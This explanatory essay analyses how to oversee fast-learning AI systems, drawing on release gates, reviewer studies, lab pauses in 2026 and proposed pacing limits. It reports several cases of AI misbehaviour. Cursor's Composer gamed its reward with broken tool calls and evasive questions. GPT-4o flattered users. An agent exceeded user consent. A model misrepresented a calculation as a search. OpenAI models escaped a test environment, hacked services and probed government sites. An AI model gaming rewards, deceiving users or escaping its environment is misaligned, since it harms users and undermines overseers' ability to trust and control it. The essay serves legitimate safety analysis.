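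Experienced users often supervise an agent by interrupting it instead of approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% with experience. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic argues against rules that require approval of every action, and says that people should instead be able to watch and step in when it matters.

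That advice depends on the agent's speed. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is about 12.5 hours of learner time at S = 1,000. A person watching such a learner could not step in halfway through a bad lesson unless the developer had already slowed the learner down.

### The GPT-4o update

Reviewers have a harder job at a gate on learning than at a gate on actions, because they have to judge the updated model itself, and a fault may appear only across many conversations. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, passed such a gate with a serious fault, sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the case in detail.

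OpenAI had four main kinds of check:

- automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of personality;
- safety tests, mostly for direct harm by malicious users;
- hands-on sessions with experienced staff, known informally as "vibe checks";
- a trial with a small number of users, comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of people using the old version.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please people at the expense of honesty. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

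The automated tests generally looked good, and the people in the trial seemed to like the new version. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the test results and user ratings, and decided to launch.

OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Employees gave reporters a somewhat different account. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a discussion channel about its sycophancy. If so, the reviewers had identified the fault before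 the release but could not stop the release.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints came quickly, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began returning to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

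The expert testers had already noticed something wrong, so more time to think would probably not have helped them, but a longer trial might have. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone who enjoys compliments on the first day may be tired of them, or dependent on them, by the thirtieth. Slowing the release would have been useful if OpenAI had spent the time collecting evidence of such changes.

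OpenAI then changed its review process, promising to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and user ratings look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests, planned an optional early trial for some releases, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing.

### A new version every five hours

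Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates some of its models far more often. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The model learns from whether people accept its suggestions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

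0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model does best by making a suggestion only when users are more than 25% likely to accept it. Its developers chose that threshold, but users judge the suggestions in the course of their ordinary work. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% higher proportion of them.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release an improved version of Composer, its coding agent, as often as every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs automated tests to check that the new version is not significantly worse, and releases it if the results are good.

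The description includes no step requiring a person to approve each version. At one version every five hours, Cursor would produce about 34 a week, only eight of them during a 40-hour working week. If a person had to approve each one, a version that finished in the evening would wait until morning. Cursor could stop training in the meantime or continue with data from an older version. Jackson and colleagues want to avoid old data because it makes training harder and increases the risk of overoptimisation.

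Fast retraining also gave Composer opportunities for reward gaming, which means raising its score without doing what its developers wanted. Composer calls tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded examples with broken tool calls. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided the penalty for failure. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples.

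A second case was harder to recognise. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. The rate of editing would have fallen sharply if the developers had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

A person reading a handful of these conversations might have approved them all, because asking about an unclear request is usually good behaviour. The fault was visible only in the numbers. With GPT-4o, the numbers looked good, but people noticed the problem by talking to the model. A gate therefore needs both measurements and people's impressions of the model, and a rule for what happens when they disagree.

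Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is harder to get away with when the learner deals with real users, because people who want to finish a job notice when it goes badly. This argument is more convincing for code than for conversation. A programmer soon finds out if a program doesn't work, but someone who receives bad advice along with a compliment may give it a high rating. The values of a learner raised like a child would be closer to advice than to code. Cursor also reported unexpected reward gaming in a later version of Composer, Composer 2.5, which it trained with many more synthetic tasks.

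### What a useful review needs

A reviewer first needs something they can understand. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions about an AI agent's requests. In one example, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file's contents came from.

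| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The full history in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Organising them seems to have helped further, but after adjustment the difference between the last two rows was still consistent with no effect. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people using either of these displays approved seven unsafe requests out of 30. A useful summary of a learner would show what it had been taught since the last review, how its behaviour had changed, and which events supported each claim. Reviewers could still miss subtle faults with long histories.

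The reviewer must also be able to judge what they see. The people who tried the new GPT-4o were in a poor position to judge its flattery, because the flattery was part of what made the model pleasant to use. Caregivers who grow fond of a learner could have the same difficulty, so a developer should include reviewers who have no relationship with the learner.

A developer can measure how well reviewers catch faults by adapting the method Anthropic used on its testers. Engineers could teach a fault to a copy of the learner, put samples of the copy's behaviour into some reviews, and record how often reviewers notice the fault. If they notice it less often late in a shift, the shifts are too long.

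Reviewers with good judgement can achieve little if they can't block a launch. The GPT-4o testers could report that something felt wrong, but OpenAI could launch the model over their objections. Giving every tester a permanent veto would stop many good versions. A better rule might let one experienced reviewer hold a version until someone has investigated the objection. The GPT-4o investigation need not have taken long, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

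Finally, rejecting an update or discovering its faults late does little good without an acceptable version to return to. OpenAI replaced the April version of GPT-4o with one from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the March version. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-5, which validated users less, became the default in August.

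A less serious fault shows another way a return can be incomplete. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which rewarded metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. The habit had also spread to responses that didn't use the personality.

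A single mention of a goblin did no harm, so the change did not seem especially alarming. Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4. A gate that compares each version only with the last approved one can miss this kind of drift, because every approval moves the standard a little. Supervisors should also compare the learner with a much older version that they still trust.

OpenAI removed the reward in training and filtered creature words from the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and some of its training examples already mentioned goblins. OpenAI had to instruct the model to suppress the habit in Codex, the company's coding agent. A learner's caregivers would face the same problem if they returned it to an earlier state and then taught it from conversations recorded after the fault appeared.

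### Letting AI assistants review

If people are inattentive and slow, a developer might ask AI assistants to do most of the reviewing. Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous commands supports this. Its automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%, and did no worse in long sessions. Human testers caught only six that it had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked to 943.

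A harmful lesson, though, may not be as clearly dangerous as those commands were. An earlier version of the automatic reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" some work did not give the agent permission to overwrite the work's history. More computing power may not settle whether a user has consented if the user has never said what they want.

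A learner's gate could use two of the design's precautions. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because those might persuade it to approve something it shouldn't. The system also escalates to a person after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session.

AI can also help review a new version of a model before release. In 2026, OpenAI began taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last response and having the new model write its own. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes using this method to estimate how often models would show each of 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the median estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical estimate would be 15 or about 7.

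An automated search of the new responses would also have found a fault that OpenAI had not listed, in which a model used a web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. The method also makes it harder for a model to behave well only when it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost 100% of traditional tests.

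But the method cannot reliably measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. It also examines one response at a time, so it could miss harm that builds up over weeks of conversation. Some checks depend on reading the model's written reasoning, and would fail if future models reasoned less openly. For a learner with a caregiver, old conversations might be a poor guide to how it would behave after the relationship had changed.

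If an AI assistant did most of the reviewing, a learner's speed would depend much less on human speed. Suppose the assistant spends ten seconds on each learner-day and sends one in twenty to a person for a ten-minute review. At S = 1,000, an eighteen-year childhood would take less than ten days and 55 hours of human review, compared with 52 days and 1,096 hours if a person reviewed every learner-day. The learner would still have to wait when the assistant found something that people had not yet decided how to judge.

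Such decisions can take a long time. OpenAI noticed the goblins in November and retired the Nerdy personality in March. Codex helped find the cause by comparing responses that mentioned creatures with responses that didn't. But users and employees noticed the habit first, and somebody had to decide whether it was charming or a fault. A learner at S = 1,000 that kept learning for those four months would have gained more than 300 years of experience. If the question had been about cruelty instead of goblins, the developer would have needed to stop the learner until people had an answer.

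People would also have to check the assistant. Suppose it passes 6,246 days of the childhood without human review, and seven of them contain something harmful. A person who rechecks a random 1% has only about a 7% chance of seeing any of the seven. People would learn much more about the assistant's catch rate by planting faults, as they would with human reviewers, but only for the kinds of faults they thought to plant. OpenAI's release tests, for example, did not include sycophancy before April 2025.

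## The cost of holding a learner back when rivals do not

AI assistants can take over much of the reviewing, but conversation and play with people happen at human speed however fast the learner is. A developer who insists on them will finish later than a competitor who skips them.

### How live contact limits a fast childhood

Let f be the share of an upbringing that needs live human contact. That share takes as long as it would for a child, and the rest goes S times faster. The whole upbringing therefore takes this fraction of its normal length:

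f + (1 − f) ÷ S.

With S = 1,000 and f = 0.2 (4.8 hours of contact in each day of learner time), an upbringing that normally lasts 18 years takes about 3.6 years. If f falls to 0.02 (29 minutes of contact), it takes about 4.5 months.

| Speed ratio | f = 0.2 | f = 0.02 | No live contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 years | 2.1 years | 1.8 years |
| 100 | 3.7 years | 6.4 months | 66 days |
| 1,000 | 3.6 years | 4.5 months | 6.6 days |
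| 1,000,000 | 3.6 years | 4.3 months | 9.5 minutes |

Raising S from 1,000 to 1,000,000 saves only five or six days if the learner needs live contact, because contact already takes up nearly all of the time. The upbringing can never be more than 1/f times faster than a child's, which is 5 times for f = 0.2 and 50 times for f = 0.02. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and it applies to any program with a part that extra processors cannot speed up.

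A developer in a hurry would gain far more by reducing f. Cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 saves 1.8 years. But nobody knows how much contact a brain-like learner would need. If Byrnes is right that people learn mostly by watching, f could be very small. However, the babies learned Mandarin sounds from people but not from recordings, which is a reason to expect a larger value.

The formula also assumes that a caregiver is available whenever the learner needs one. At f = 0.02, the upbringing involves about 3,160 hours of contact, which would take one person working 40 hours a week a year and a half. At f = 0.2, it involves about 31,600 hours, or 15 years for the same person. To approach the figures in the table, caregivers would have to work in shifts round the clock, and the learner would have to get used to several of them.

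### What copying and sharing can save

The money is easier to recover than the time. At $50 an hour, caregivers' wages for 31,600 hours of contact come to about $1.6 million. A school has to teach every child from scratch, but a developer can raise one learner and copy its saved state. With 10,000 copies, the wages come to $158 per copy.

Copying also makes extra supervision cheap. Another hour adds half a cent to the cost of each copy, and a bad lesson that the caregivers miss goes into all 10,000, so a developer who plans to make many copies has good reason to spend more on raising the original. But the developer can't make any copies until the original is ready. If the developer invents a better learning algorithm in the meantime, the saved state may not work with it, and the new learner may have to be raised from the start.

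Waiting also leaves expensive computers idle, even when no person is involved. In ordinary synchronous training, a language model writes a batch of answers, a reward model scores them, and the language model learns from the scores before it writes any more, so some of the chips are idle at each stage. In *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024), Noukhovitch and colleagues let the model write new answers while it learned from those of a slightly older version. A chatbot with eight billion parameters trained about 40% faster, and a smaller model learned to solve school mathematics problems about 70% faster, with no loss of final performance in either case. AReaL, a later system for training reasoning models, had a reported speedup of more than two and a half times in the best case. Reasoning models write answers of very different lengths, and a synchronous system has to wait for the longest one in each batch.

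Those waits last seconds or minutes. Waiting for people can waste much more time. In the earlier example, a ten-minute review for each learner-day left the learner idle 87% of the time, so each hour of learning occupied the hardware for almost eight hours. The developer could run about eight learners in turn on the same chips, with one running while reviewers examine the other seven. This would keep the chips busy, but it would require seven reviewers on duty at a time, and each childhood would still take 52 days.

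### The argument from competition

A developer with no rivals could simply accept the delay. The case against slowing down alone has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Holding a learner back costs its developer some of its lead.
2. A rival that does not hold back gains what the developer loses.
3. The rival is less careful.
4. Whoever builds a very capable AI first largely determines how safe everyone is.
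5. So holding back makes nobody safer, and may make everyone less safe.

Some invented numbers show how much the conclusion depends on the length of the delay. Suppose a careful developer that rushes has a 60% chance of finishing first. Its AI would then have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, against 20% for its rival's. The total risk is

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%.

If the developer takes its time, the risk from its own AI falls to 4%, but its chance of finishing first falls to some lower value, w. The total risk becomes

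w × 4% + (1 − w) × 20% = 20% − w × 16%.

The total risk is below 14% as long as w, the chance of finishing first after the delay, is above 37.5%. A delay that reduces this chance from 60% to 50% lowers the total risk to 12%, while one that reduces it to 30% raises the total to 15.2%. So even if all four premises are true, they count only against long delays. If a rival needed only a few months, an upbringing of 3.6 years would probably raise the total risk, but one of 4.5 months might lower it.

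The premise about finishing first matters just as much. If both AIs are eventually used and each can cause a disaster independently, a developer that takes its time reduces the total risk from 28% to about 23%, however late it finishes. The premise about the careless rival is also somewhat suspect, because two companies can each believe it of the other and they can't both be right.

### Who slowed down in 2026

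The two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, both held back some of their training in 2026, which gives the argument a rough test.

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes the response as a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while smaller runs continued.

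Anthropic did not follow OpenAI. It said its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios noted that they might now release models on different schedules. During those weeks, events looked much as the competitive argument predicts.

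In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Sam Altman told employees that OpenAI might slow down and that he hoped its rivals would too. But an agreement between competitors could conflict with antitrust law, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*. Even willing companies may therefore need a government's help to slow down together.

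OpenAI then paused training again. One of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and its agents had probed government websites. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

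On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that the pause had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, and *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises their wider point that a lab holding back alone can lose ground. The disadvantage from an 11-day pause is hard to verify, and a company has an interest in presenting its caution as a sacrifice. Still, OpenAI paused even though idle chips and late products cost money.

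Unlike OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic's delay did not follow an incident. On the same day as the OpenAI essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was postponing the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long early stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The main reasons he gave were to improve the security around the model's weights and the quality of its alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

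The year therefore gives mixed evidence on whether rivals exploit a pause. Anthropic saw no need for one in August, but by the end of November it had chosen a longer delay than either of OpenAI's pauses. Nobody can tell how much of this change was a response to OpenAI and how much was a response to the same worrying incidents. The two companies never paused together by agreement, and other developers could carry on.

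### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei accepts part of the competitive argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he proposed slowing the improvement of AI without halting it. His first reason was that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI had become better at building AI. He also feared that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over computers across the whole internet.

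Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The first step was the only one Anthropic committed to taking alone. Amodei argued that if developers slowed together, they could do the necessary safety work without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead.

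He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Studying the alignment of models from that period was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because current models show in detail what can go wrong. Pausing a learner likewise helps only if its supervisor knows what to look for.

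*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are too great to give up, and he believes that people can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

He also describes how careful companies can influence their rivals, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He reports that after a few recruits do so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If this is right, a rival may copy a precaution instead of exploiting it. But the effect is likely to be greatest for precautions that are visible and easy to adopt. Slowing a learner's development is harder to copy than an evaluation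 programme, because the rival would have to accept the same delay.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sees a drawback in the strategy of staying in front. Amodei admits that a leading company does more to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt its safety practices, which he considers badly inadequate. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can still have this influence from second place, which weakens the case for staying in front no matter what.

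### What a waiting period achieves

*Recursive self-improvement* is the use of AI models to build better AI models. It already happens to some degree, since models write code for filtering training data and make calculations on chips more efficient. Amodei wants to prevent the extreme form, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding.

Under a new rule that it calls an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. The company can still use the new model for other purposes during that time, and older models can still help with the research. For legislation, Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially.

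Amodei defends the shorter wait by arguing that even a limited delay prevents the tightest loop, in which a new model immediately starts to improve the next one (quoted in Reece, *Today's AI safety posts*, 2026). The delay also gives human researchers more time to study the model first. The wait could grow longer, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). But it would still end after a set time, possibly before the researchers understood the model.

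In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimated what these measures would achieve.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| A 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

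These estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. The estimate for the shorter wait assumes that the rule applies throughout the period of rapid progress. The delays probably grow over time because each new generation of AI has to wait again.

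Lifland estimates that postponing the pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". Capabilities are delayed by less than the run is because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. A run that starts in January can use whatever the company learned in December, so it may produce a better model than a run that started in November.

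If the estimate is roughly right, Anthropic would lose very little of its lead by postponing the run, but the rest of the world would also gain very little extra time. A company can easily pause alone when the pause leaves its research untouched, but a pause that really delays dangerous AI is harder to make alone. The six weeks may still be worthwhile for the better security and alignment work Anthropic wants to do during that time.

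### Critics who want more

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days. Häggström considers this optimistic because there may be fewer generations left and continued work during each wait could cancel some of the delay. His total is higher than Lifland's estimates for the same wait, but both come to weeks or a few months.

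Häggström compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who has slowed down a little, when the only safe course is to stop. He also objects that Amodei recommends the longer waits for everyone but won't adopt them unless competitors do the same. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its rivals do. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), a position the blogger Scott Alexander has argued against.

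This moral principle applies whatever rivals do, but we can't use it to work out how much time a lone stop would gain. If a rival is two months behind and keeps going at the same speed, the first dangerous AI arrives at most two months later, even if the leading company stops for good. Any further benefit would have to come from raising awareness. A company that gave up enormous profits out of fear might persuade a government or a rival that had ignored its written warnings. Nobody has tried this, so we can only guess at its effect. If a company that is already behind stops, it doesn't delay the leader, but it does remove one source of danger.

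Lifland agrees that the present measures are too weak but emphasizes the role of governments more. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he concludes the two countries probably have to slow down together. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing the race, while looking for ways to slow China down.

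Amodei seems to expect less from an international agreement and more from careful work in the United States. He and Lifland therefore disagree mostly about how long alignment will take. If an extra year or two is enough, the United States might be able to use part of its lead to work on safety and still remain ahead, but no lead is long enough if alignment takes a decade.

Any joint slowdown must also be verifiable. When Anthropic earlier suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing, it said that the leading labs would have to take part and have a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine. Amodei's embedded evaluators partly address such doubts, since outsiders working inside a company can see whether it keeps to its own limits.

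### Limits on pretraining loss

A shared limit also needs something to measure. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning changes its behaviour. The model reads a passage in tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

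loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p.

A lower loss means better prediction. Researchers often convert loss into *perplexity*, which is e^loss. A loss of 0.9 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, which is about the uncertainty of choosing between two or three equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

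He expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He therefore wants developers to adopt "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only after people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a definite milestone. His example is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the proposal in full.

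This is better than a waiting period in one respect, because the limit stays in place until people have made progress. But at the 2026 rate, the loss falls by 0.02, the width of Pachocki's range, in about seven weeks. Developers would have to agree on the limit and the milestone quickly, or they might pass the limit while still discussing it. They would also face commercial pressure to declare the milestone reached.

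Publishing the figures had its own drawback. Pachocki acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Less than two weeks later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In this small example, a rival matched a disadvantageous step instead of exploiting it.

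### Objections to a loss limit

Kaplan welcomes shared measures but has several objections to a limit based on loss. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the companies' losses fall but not the loss values. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their loss per token lower.

Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If one model divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.67. A minimum allowed loss of 0.70 per token would stop only the second model. Developers can correct for this by measuring loss per character, and OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment is not hard. Agreeing on a common test text may be harder, since a company could include similar text in its training data or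 leave it out.

A company could also stay within the limit by deliberately raising its model's loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model could surely be extremely capable without using the letter "Z". Such a model would have a higher loss because it would predict ordinary text less well.

Kaplan's most serious objection is that the loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, reproduces some of his figures, which compare loss with an index of general capability.

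| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 is far more capable. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table and still scores below o1 and o3. Under a limit on loss, GPT-4.5 would have counted as the most advanced of the four.

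Under such a limit, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Lorica (2026) also notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems. For example, Cursor's coding agent learned during reinforcement learning to make broken tool calls to avoid penalties. A limit that pushed companies toward this kind of training might produce models that are less capable on paper but harder to supervise.

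Companies could also use the time at the limit to find better training methods, and might then advance all at once when the limit rose. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers limits on the computing power companies devote to AI research, followed by waiting periods like those Anthropic has begun to try. Larsen and colleagues also rank a loss limit below other proposals, but think it would do some good and could be part of a better system. Kaplan himself wants to track general capability together with the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

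### One learner or a series of models

These measures control how quickly a company moves from one model to the next, whereas gating an upbringing controls how far a single learner develops before someone checks it. For a conventional model, a waiting period can partly serve as a gate, because what researchers learn about the model at the start of the period is still true at the end.

A learner that never stops learning would gain 38 years of experience if it ran throughout a 14-day wait at S = 1,000. It would obey Anthropic's rule as long as it did not help to build its successor, but by the end it would be very different from the learner the researchers had begun to study. They would have to pause or gate it as well.

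Loss limits carry over even less well. They apply to pretraining, which comes before a language model learns from rewards. A brain-like learner would learn from observation and reward at the same time, so there might be no pretraining loss to limit. Even if developers could measure how well it predicted events, they would learn little about how it treated people. But a gate doesn't stop a company from designing a more powerful learner while the present one is growing up.

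The length of the delay also differs when a learner is raised mostly through live contact. Lifland's figure of two or three days depends on research making up for lost time, which it can't do here because new algorithms don't make caregivers talk faster. If such an upbringing stops for six weeks, it finishes six weeks later, unless the developer finds a way for the learner to manage with less contact. If each new design also needs its own upbringing, the developer faces this delay again with every generation, while a rival that trains on recordings avoids it.

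A rival could also steal the results of a slow upbringing. The learner's saved state is a set of files, and a rival who copied them after the caregivers' 3.6 years of work would skip the wait. A developer who chooses the slow route therefore needs strong security from the beginning. This need was one of Anthropic's reasons for delaying its next model.
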